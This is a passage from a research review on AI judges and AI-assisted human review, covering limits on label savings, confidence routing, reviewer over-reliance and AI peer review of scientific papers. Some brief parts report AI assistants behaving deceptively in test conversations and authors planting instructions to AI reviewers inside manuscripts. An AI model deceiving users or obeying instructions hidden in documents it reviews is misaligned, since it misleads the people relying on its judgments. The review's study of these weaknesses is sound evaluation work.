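Dorner and colleagues also give a cap for better judges. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, it can't reduce the expert labels needed by more than a factor of 2/ε. A judge with half the model's error rate could reduce them by up to a factor of 4, and one with a tenth of it by up to 20. The judge with 86% agreement made 0.7 times as many mistakes as the model, which gives a cap of 2.9, but its actual factor was 1.51.

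An AI judge saves much less expert labelling if it makes the same mistakes as the model. On yes-or-no questions, if the judge makes all of the model's mistakes and some others too, every model answer it rejects is right. The judge then reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125, a saving of 11%.

### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factors on existing benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, many of them professional or academic, they replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers and compared the resulting scores with the real ones. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

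They also looked at each subject separately. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factor varied a lot between subjects but never reached two. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and one with Llama. So a judge somewhat better than the model it judged rarely gave large savings.

Letting the judge give a probability instead of a firm verdict helped a little. When the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave probabilities, the factor was still below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 but slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

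On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. The formula for ρ explains this result better than the theorem does. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 85% of the time. For a model that wins half its comparisons, that rate of agreement gives a factor of 1.96 if the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses. The theorem's conditions would rarely hold here, because few models win 85% of their comparisons.

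All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are far more accurate, but so are the models they judge, and the cap depends only on their relative accuracy.

### Attempts to get round the limit

The theorem assumes a random sample, so one option is to choose more carefully which outputs experts label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten bins by the AI judge's score and had people label the same proportion of each bin. On three sets of human preferences, ignoring the scores gave 1.07 to 1.62 times as much squared error for the same number of labels. Correcting the estimate as well reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible weights, because both methods use the same information.

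Evaluators can also collect more labels where the judge seems uncertain. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that concentrating labels where outcomes are expected to vary most gives up to 28% less squared error than random sampling. But this can increase error when a judge is overconfident. Liu and colleagues tried it on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Error fell for 13 of them, by up to 50%, but rose by 72% for one. For that system, the judge was almost sure that the evidence supported every answer in the bin it scored highest, so the method cut the labels there from 25 to 5. People found that only 77% of the answers in that bin were supported.

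Another approach is to accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. Squared error fell by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also divided the outputs into groups, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce. These gains are useful but far too small to replace most of the experts.

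Adding more AI judges helps only to a limited extent, because their mistakes overlap. Li, Yu and Li found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) that a panel of 32 AI judges estimated the spread of human opinion on language questions about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. They calculated that more judges of the same kind would barely improve the estimate.

Savings can be even smaller when comparing two versions of a model. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) points out that successive versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves the judge few differences to detect. With 80 labelled coding tasks, adding AI verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%, equivalent to saving about 10% of the labels. Reusing the judge's error rates from the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges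 also accepted a larger share of the failed work of more capable agents, so a correction based on an older agent can be badly out of date.

An organisation with both routine and unusual outputs should therefore give a disproportionate share of its expert labels to the unusual ones. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.8 for 500 outputs and 0.3 for another 500, and the cheapest design takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second. If judges are weaker on novel or specialised work, the average savings across the two groups would overstate the savings on that work.

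### Where the limit does not apply

The cap of two no longer applies when the judge is more accurate than the model. Access to search tools or a reference answer can give the judge this advantage, even if it is otherwise the same as the model. An expert can write a reference answer once and use it to test many models, whereas a label on one model's answer is of little use for testing another.

Some outputs are also much easier to check than to produce. In Liu and colleagues' test of answers with citations, the judge only had to decide whether the cited evidence supported the answer. Estimates that ignored its scores had up to 2.96 times as much squared error, which is equivalent to a saving factor of nearly three when the pool of answers is large. The gap between checking and producing is even wider for formal proofs.

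The theorem is also about averages, but many reviewers need a verdict on a particular output. Knowing that the judge is too lenient by six points overall doesn't help a lawyer decide whether to file a brief. Of the answers that the judge with 86% agreement accepts, 92% are right. That might be good enough for sorting customer emails, but not for court filings, and correcting the average doesn't show which 8% are wrong.

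Finally, the theorem counts labels but doesn't account for how long each one takes. A review assistant that halves the time per label also halves the total expert time, whatever the value of ρ. Combined with a judge that saves a third of the labels, it would cut 200 hours of work to about 67. However, the correction only works if the expert labels are right. If an expert relies too much on an assistant that makes the same mistakes as the judge, the expert's labels will repeat those mistakes, and the judge will look less biased than it is.

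## Do human reviewers gain less where the assistant is unsure?

Reviewers gain less from an AI assistant's verdicts where those verdicts are less reliable. But an assistant can also find evidence or suggest possibilities that the reviewer hadn't considered, and this can help as much on unusual cases as on common ones. How much reviewers gain also depends heavily on how skilled they already are.

### Sending uncertain statements to people

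*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed experiment. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as ground truth.

They then built an AI fact-checker by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on human demonstrations. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and kept the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of remaining runs that gave that verdict, which was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

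The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. These people could search the web but had no AI help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among those who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was instead less accurate than the majority vote, at 60.5% against 71.3%. Confidence routing, in which people decided those 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

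The size of the improvement follows from a simple formula:

gain from routing = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

People received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them than the AI, so overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Identifying the cases that are hard for the AI isn't enough, because people may find them just as hard. The gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on.

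Routing does not catch mistakes the AI makes with confidence. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and only 111 of these were among the 280 sent to human reviewers. The other 125 would have passed without review, so even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

### What the reviewers see

The 280 uncertain sentences are a demanding test for a review assistant, because the AI was less accurate on them than the people it was supposed to help. Jain and colleagues divided Prolific participants into ten groups of about 72 people and gave each group a different amount of help:

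- One group worked without AI.
- One saw the AI's search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- One saw a debate, in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate.
- The other six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, in some cases with the evidence.

Only the group with search results and evidence did significantly better than the group without AI. Its members were individually right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without AI. (The second figure is 67.3% in the paper's appendix, which fits the breakdown below.) Search results alone made almost no difference, and people who saw the debate scored 64.9%, perhaps because it was so long that they ignored it.

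The reason for the difference becomes clearer when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

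(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but caused serious over-reliance when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a small overall improvement that was not statistically significant. Seeing evidence helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. A reader who sees only a useful quotation may draw the right conclusion from it even if the AI that found it did not.

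These figures also give a rough idea of when the premise should hold. Let r be the share of cases where the AI is right, g the reviewer's gain in accuracy on those cases, and l the loss on the cases where it is wrong. Then

net gain = r × g − (1 − r) × l

With reasoning and verdicts, g is 14.7 points and l is 16.5. With evidence, g is 8.0 points and l is −2.5, because people did slightly better even when the AI was wrong. If g and l stay constant as the AI's accuracy changes, the net gains are as follows.

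| AI's accuracy | Gain from evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Gain from search results and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +12 points | +7 points |
| 60% | +2 points | +6 points |
| 40% | −4 points | +5 points |

In reality g and l would change with the material, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that an organisation that chose its assistant by testing it on routine work would display the verdicts, which would be the worse choice for work that is hard for the AI.

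The evidence for the better display is not very strong. With nine kinds of help compared against one baseline, one could easily have looked good by chance, and the result (p = 0.023) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. In a similar test with a bonus for accuracy, people with evidence scored 72.4% and people without AI scored 68.9%. This 3.5-point difference was smaller than the 6-point difference in the main test and not statistically significant. The bonus did not prevent over-reliance on the AI's verdicts either.

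Jain and colleagues later collected more ratings of each sentence from people who saw the evidence. A majority vote of these ratings was correct for 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining it with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave the study's best overall accuracy, 91.3%, compared with 89.3% without assistance. However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

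### More skilled reviewers

Practice made a large difference. In a final round with the same pool of participants, individuals working without AI scored 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% originally.

On the 280 uncertain sentences, these practised raters were 74.1% accurate without AI. Showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them everything (evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence) reduced it to 70.0%. With routing, a majority vote was 90.3% accurate overall without assistance and 90.5% with evidence.

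The final round also tests the premise fairly directly. People with AI help were more accurate overall than people without it, but they were no better or worse on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Their gains must have come from sentences where the AI was more confident, as the premise implies. These gains were of limited use, though, because the AI alone was still more accurate overall than the people it assisted.

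CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2024 to criticise computer code, had shown a similar limit. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not outperform the model alone.

Experienced professionals can also gain less than trainees on the same cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, radiologists in Singapore read breast scans with and without AI. With AI, accuracy rose by 3.1 points for junior residents and 4.3 for senior residents, but the 1.6-point rise for consultants was not statistically significant.

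This complicates any comparison between routine and specialised work. Organisations often give routine outputs to junior staff and specialised ones to experts. Gains could then be smaller on the specialised outputs because experts have less to learn from the assistant, even if it is equally good on both.

### Non-specialists judging specialised work

People who don't know a field have much more room to improve. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 Prolific participants two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants answered, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%.

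That gain of 16 points is close to the 18 points that Bowman and colleagues found on exam questions. There is therefore no sign that more specialised subjects reduced the gain, although the models and questions were different. But GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it the questions directly, so the participants would have done better by accepting its answers.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. This had no significant effect on their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate on questions that the model got wrong. When people overcame a wrong answer from the model, it was often by getting it to contradict itself, which wouldn't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

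A second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions from the same fields. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 suggested researching.

The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-specialist. For example, one question asked for the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", but that phrase was the same in both translations, so checking it could not show which was better.

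Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered the others' scores, but the result suggests that some of an assistant's apparent benefit disappears when the people working without it have time to look things up.

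Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues think this is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A long answer in an unfamiliar field usually contains many true statements, and a non-specialist who verifies several of them may then trust the conclusion without checking the wrong step.

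In the March 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are little evidence of whether better ones could work.

### A wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up to the DeepMind study, tests whether the earlier results carry over to other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested specialist knowledge, some required fact-checking or reading a long document, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a conversation was being deceptive. The AI model was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people took part through Prolific.

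Routing questions between the AI and people barely improved accuracy. On the 952 questions in the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain was real. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy only to about 78%.

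The researchers also selected questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 of these questions in the final test, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

As in the DeepMind study, people benefited most when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but people were no less accurate than they had been alone, so it is not over-reliance in the strict sense.

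Of the 122 questions, 23 came from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests of expert-level academic knowledge. Individual accuracy rose from 20% to 29% on those 23 questions and from 30% to 40% on the other 99. People gained about as much on the specialist questions as on the rest, but the comparison is rough because there were so few specialist questions.

This comparison covers only questions on which the AI was unsure. The researchers didn't collect assisted answers for the other questions, so the study can't show whether people would have gained more where the AI was confident. It also can't show how experts would have done, since the participants were members of the public.

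### Specialists and rare diseases

Medicine provides better evidence about specialists, because researchers can compare common and rare diseases within one field. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disorders. Its AI system, PULSE, combined a language model adapted to medicine with a search engine for scientific papers.

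The diseases fell into three groups by incidence: 0.01% to 1%, 0.001% to 0.01%, and below 0.001%. Without AI, junior specialists gave the right main diagnosis in 34.6% of all cases but in 25.6% of those in the rarest group. PULSE was right in 57.3% of all cases, and the one senior specialist in 65.9%.

Huang and colleagues report that PULSE's accuracy stayed stable as diseases became rarer, but their data only weakly support this. They estimate that its odds of being right fell by 22% from each group of diseases to the next rarer one, compared with 31% for the junior specialists. They had one PULSE diagnosis for each of 82 cases, too few to distinguish its decline from no decline.

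Five junior specialists then saw PULSE's output and diagnosed the cases again. For the most common group of diseases, their accuracy rose by 10 to 35 points. For the rarest group, it reached 47% to 50%, 21 to 24 points above the junior specialists' average without AI. So they gained about as much on the rarest diseases as on the most common ones, probably because their unaided accuracy fell at least as fast as PULSE's on rarer diseases, leaving them just as much room to improve.

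This is evidence against the premise, but it comes from five doctors who were much less accurate than the AI. A senior specialist, the obvious person to consult about an extremely rare disease, might gain far less. Even the most common diseases in the comparison were fairly rare, so there was no truly routine work to compare with. The doctors were also considering each case for a second time, which may have helped them regardless of the AI.

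Two other studies suggest that an assistant can help specialists even when it performs worse than they do. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a commercial product on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones break easily. The product had been 90% accurate on adults in earlier research but was only 75% accurate on these children. It was worse than the radiologists, but they found fractures more accurately with its help. When they changed a decision to match the AI's, the change was usually correct.

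The AI was therefore weaker on the rare disease, as the premise about competence predicts, but it was still useful there. The study didn't measure how much the AI helped the same radiologists with ordinary fractures, so they could have gained less from it on the rare disease.

In the other study, *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy in Rare and Common Fundus Diseases* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), 19 eye doctors diagnosed 104 photographs of the back of the eye, covering common and rare diseases. The AI's first suggestion was right only 31% of the time, less often than the least accurate doctor. But its five most likely diagnoses included the right one 80% of the time, and 18 of the 19 doctors improved with its help.

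A list of possible diagnoses can remind a specialist of a disease they would recognise but hadn't thought of. The AI doesn't need to pick the right diagnosis from the list, because the specialist can do that. Showing evidence without a verdict has a similar benefit. A list may be especially useful for rare diseases, which doctors seldom have in mind.

Doctors with more than ten years' experience improved from 62.3% to 69.0%, and those with up to five years from 48.5% to 57.4%. The experienced doctors therefore gained somewhat less, but still a useful amount. Wang and colleagues say the help was particularly valuable for rare diseases, but these figures combine rare and common diseases. The doctors had also seen the same photographs a week earlier, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity.

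Most research on this question covers only rare diseases, so it can show that doctors benefit from AI, but not whether they benefit less than they would on common diseases. For example, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers only rare blood disorders, and *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers only rare bone and joint disorders.

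Specialists can also lose some of the benefit by rejecting good advice. *RareLens* (2026) describes an AI system for rare diseases that substantially improved doctors' accuracy, but the doctors using it were still less accurate than the system alone. Doctors may find its most valuable suggestions the hardest to believe, because rare diseases often look different from what they expect.

Crowd workers' over-reliance may be a poor guide to how specialists behave. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists rejected 30% of the blood clots that an AI system flagged in the lungs during its first year of use. They weren't simply accepting its findings, though the figure doesn't show how often they were right to reject them.

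### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar work

None of these experiments tested outputs without precedent. The DeepMind study comes closest by focusing on the sentences its AI was least sure about, but low confidence is not the same as novelty. An AI may be unsure about an ordinary sentence because its wording is ambiguous or because websites disagree. It may also be confident about something new because the new thing resembles something familiar.

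Confidence routing would miss the second kind of case, even if the AI's confidence is accurate on average. Suppose an AI judge is 95% confident in each of its verdicts on 1,000 outputs, of which 980 are routine and 20 are novel. It judges 941 of the routine outputs and 9 of the novel ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95%, which matches its confidence. But it misjudges 11 of the 20 novel outputs, and routing wouldn't send any of them to a person.

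Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on three sets of questions about deceptive AI behaviour and found that it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 82%. For these questions, sending people the ones it was least confident about would be no better than choosing at random.

An assistant can also direct a reviewer's attention to the wrong problem. Xu and colleagues had the AI break each question into smaller ones and pass those it had low confidence in to people. This method worked well for some tasks, such as questions about long documents, but it produced no correct answers on the deception questions in the low-confidence set. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI asked people to check the gardening advice but not whether the assistant giving it was behaving suspiciously.

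Those reviewers could have answered every question they received correctly and still have missed the deception. The same could happen with any new kind of mistake if the AI decides what is worth checking and doesn't recognise that the mistake is possible. Organisations can reduce this risk by having people review a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts, as well as outputs that have no close precedent, however confident the AI is about them. Both measures take reviewers' time, and the second requires a way to recognise novelty that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence.

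## What do AI reviewers catch and miss in specialised research papers?

In peer review, researchers check a paper in their field for faults before it is published. This is a useful test of whether AI review assistance is weakest on novel and specialised work, because research papers are specialised and some are novel. Specialists rate criticisms written by the best recent AI reviewers about as highly as those written by good human reviewers. But AI reviewers often misjudge what matters in a particular field, and there is little evidence that they can recognise original work.

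### Criticisms of 82 papers

The most detailed evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026). They collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they had the manuscript from before peer review and the reviews the journal received.

Three AI models reviewed the same early versions. They could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publisher's websites so that the models couldn't find the published paper or its reviews. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper.

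Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews of papers in their own subfields. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those with any significance, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For each paper, they also picked the best and worst human reviewers.

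| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by about 12 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models did about as well as the best human, and all three models clearly beat the worst human. However, every model was wrong more often than the best human. About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8% of the best human's. GPT-5.2 still scored higher because a larger share of its correct criticisms were important.

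That lead depends on significance, the rating the scientists agreed on least. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for its correctness. The AI models also had instructions to support every criticism with quotations, which probably helped their evidence scores.

The limit of five criticisms also affects the comparison, because a reviewer with only five to make will choose the most important ones, while the journals' reviewers made nearly nine on average and had no reason to leave out small points. The scientists gave top ratings on all three counts 544 times to the best human reviewers and 259 times to GPT-5.2. An author who received only GPT-5.2's review would therefore have had about half as many top-rated criticisms as one who received only the best human reviewer's.

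A longer AI review might have been just as good. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit to fifteen criticisms for a newer model, GPT-5.4, it made about seven per paper instead of four, and an AI judge still gave about 95% of them top ratings on all three counts. But the judge seems to have been lenient. It gave top ratings to 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists gave them to 60%.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any of the reviews by the journals' human reviewers, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. However, a second AI model would add fewer new criticisms than a second person, because the AI reviewers repeated each other far more than the human reviewers did.

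### What a field accepts as normal

The scientists could also comment on the AI reviews in their own words. They described weaknesses in 260 comments and strengths in 132. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer lacked knowledge of what the field accepts as normal.

In one example, GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper from an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It criticised the analysis as impossible for outsiders to reproduce, because the paper omitted certain values taken from simulations and the full statistical model. The specialist agreed that this information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant. Researchers at CERN keep such material within the collaboration, and nobody in the field expects them to publish it with every paper.

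GPT-5.2 had its facts right but misjudged how much they mattered. Similarly, the AI judges of the Thai bar exam identified the missing section of law but couldn't predict how heavily a particular examiner would penalise it.

An AI reviewer that makes such criticisms can be a good assistant to a specialist but a poor substitute for one, because the harm depends on who reads them. A particle physicist can dismiss such a criticism in seconds, but an editor from another field might ask the authors for material they can't release.

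The specialist may also be wrong. Other scientists have good reasons to want enough detail to repeat an analysis, and the specialists who rated the AI reviewers would have marked one down for objecting to their field's bad habits.

Another 46 comments were about criticisms that were too harsh or outside the scope of the paper, and 37 were about the AI reviewer calling something missing when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of future air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation to correct for it. Kim and colleagues think this error happens because a model summarises what it has read when it runs out of space, and loses details. If so, the error has little to do with specialised knowledge and could also happen with a long but routine contract.

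The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods (45 comments), inspecting code (28) and showing technical depth in the paper's speciality (27). In a paper on simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 found that the text and the algorithm gave inconsistent versions of the central formula. It then checked the code, which allowed for more than one version, so readers couldn't tell which had produced the results. The specialist was impressed, and said that they don't regularly read code for a review because it takes too long.

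These results contradict the claim that AI reviewers are generally poor at specialised work, but they support the narrower claim that AI reviewers are weak on a field's unwritten rules. The comments were voluntary, so the counts reflect what scientists thought worth mentioning rather than how often each thing happened.

The study can't show whether AI reviewers do worse on specialised or novel papers than on routine ones, because it included no routine documents and didn't sort the papers by novelty. A selective journal eventually published all 82 papers, so we don't know how well the models would have recognised a worthless one.

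### Planted errors

Another way to test AI reviewers is to plant errors in papers and count how many they find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the AI models' training data. Using two fields allows a more direct test of the premise. The errors included wrong signs in equations, inconsistent numbers, contradictions and false statements about what a cited paper had found.

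The table gives results for three models given detailed instructions and for Skepthical, a system the researchers built. Skepthical downloads and reads the cited papers and checks calculations with other software.

| AI reviewer | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 81% | 18% | 58% |
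| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% | 72% | 21% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 51% | 11% | 27% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% | 47% | 53% |

All four models caught more errors in machine learning than in astrophysics, and for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was largest for citation errors. One reason is that someone with a general knowledge of the field could spot 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. But the models also caught more of the machine-learning errors that should have required reading the cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of the literature is probably better in machine learning.

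This supports the premise for specialised work, although some of the gap must have other causes. The machine-learning papers were shorter, and the researchers used a different AI model to plant the errors in each field. GPT-5.5 also caught more of the numerical errors in machine learning (91%, compared with 80%), even though knowing the literature should make little difference to those. With a one-sentence prompt instead of detailed instructions, its overall scores were nearly equal, at 64% and 61%. However, astrophysics is a large and well-documented field, so the gap could be wider in a small one.

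Reading the cited papers removed most of the gap for citation errors, but only because Skepthical is required to read them. The researchers also tested Claude Code, an AI agent that could download papers but didn't have to. Their check of its records showed that it never downloaded any in its work on astrophysics, where it caught 27% of the citation errors.

Two other studies found similar overall detection rates on different kinds of papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics, and the best system caught 72% of them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93.

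All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about whether the authors had registered their plans in advance and whether they had reported everything they measured. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. But only a reviewer who expects such statements will notice that they are missing. An AI reviewer that doesn't know a field's norms well could therefore overlook real gaps as well as complain about harmless ones.

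The percentages depend heavily on the test. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models quickly caught them, so he replaced it with a harder one. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that caught only 27% of the errors planted in the findings, results or conclusions of 115 papers. That system used a small model, but three other methods using a much larger model each caught at most 21%. The *ProReviewer* system sometimes detected an error but left it out of its review.

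None of these studies had people review the same altered papers, so it is hard to know whether 71% is a poor score. Human reviewers may do far worse. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and still recommended publication. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw. GPT-4, a much older model than those above, could find some flaws of this kind.

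Catching errors is also less useful if a specialist has to sort through many false alarms. On papers without planted errors, Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of criticisms were clearly false. Criticisms of mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. And authors can mislead AI reviewers by planting instructions to them in a manuscript, as *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) confirmed in an experiment.

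### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The system used GPT-5 to examine each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, and then to write, criticise and revise a review. It gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

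The organisers invited authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues compared the average ratings of AI and human reviews on nine measures of quality.

AI reviews did better on six of the nine. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49). Human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors of their own (0.22) and include wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

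These ratings measure what people preferred, not whether the reviews were accurate. A respondent may agree that a review identified technical errors without having checked them all, and a long, detailed review can look thorough even if much of it is wrong. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025) also explains that the respondents were self-selected because participation was optional.

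Authors in particular had a reason to resent the human reviews, which could get their papers rejected, and they preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors also gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate any review more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would make the AI reviews look better in the combined averages.

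The 320 respondents who provided usable written comments complained most often that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

Biswas and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers caught planted errors, using 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference. This test measures accuracy more directly than the survey does.

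| Type of error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system was weakest on significance, in line with the complaints. But part of the problem was deciding what to report. The stage that looked specifically at significance caught 53% of these errors, and the final review left out some of the ones it caught.

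The complaints at AAAI-26 were about how well the AI reviews judged the importance of a paper. In the study of 82 *Nature*-family papers, scientists instead rated individual criticisms, and they found the AI ones more significant than the human ones. These findings are compatible, because a reviewer can find a serious flaw in an experiment without knowing whether the result would matter if the flaw were fixed.

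### Recognising original work

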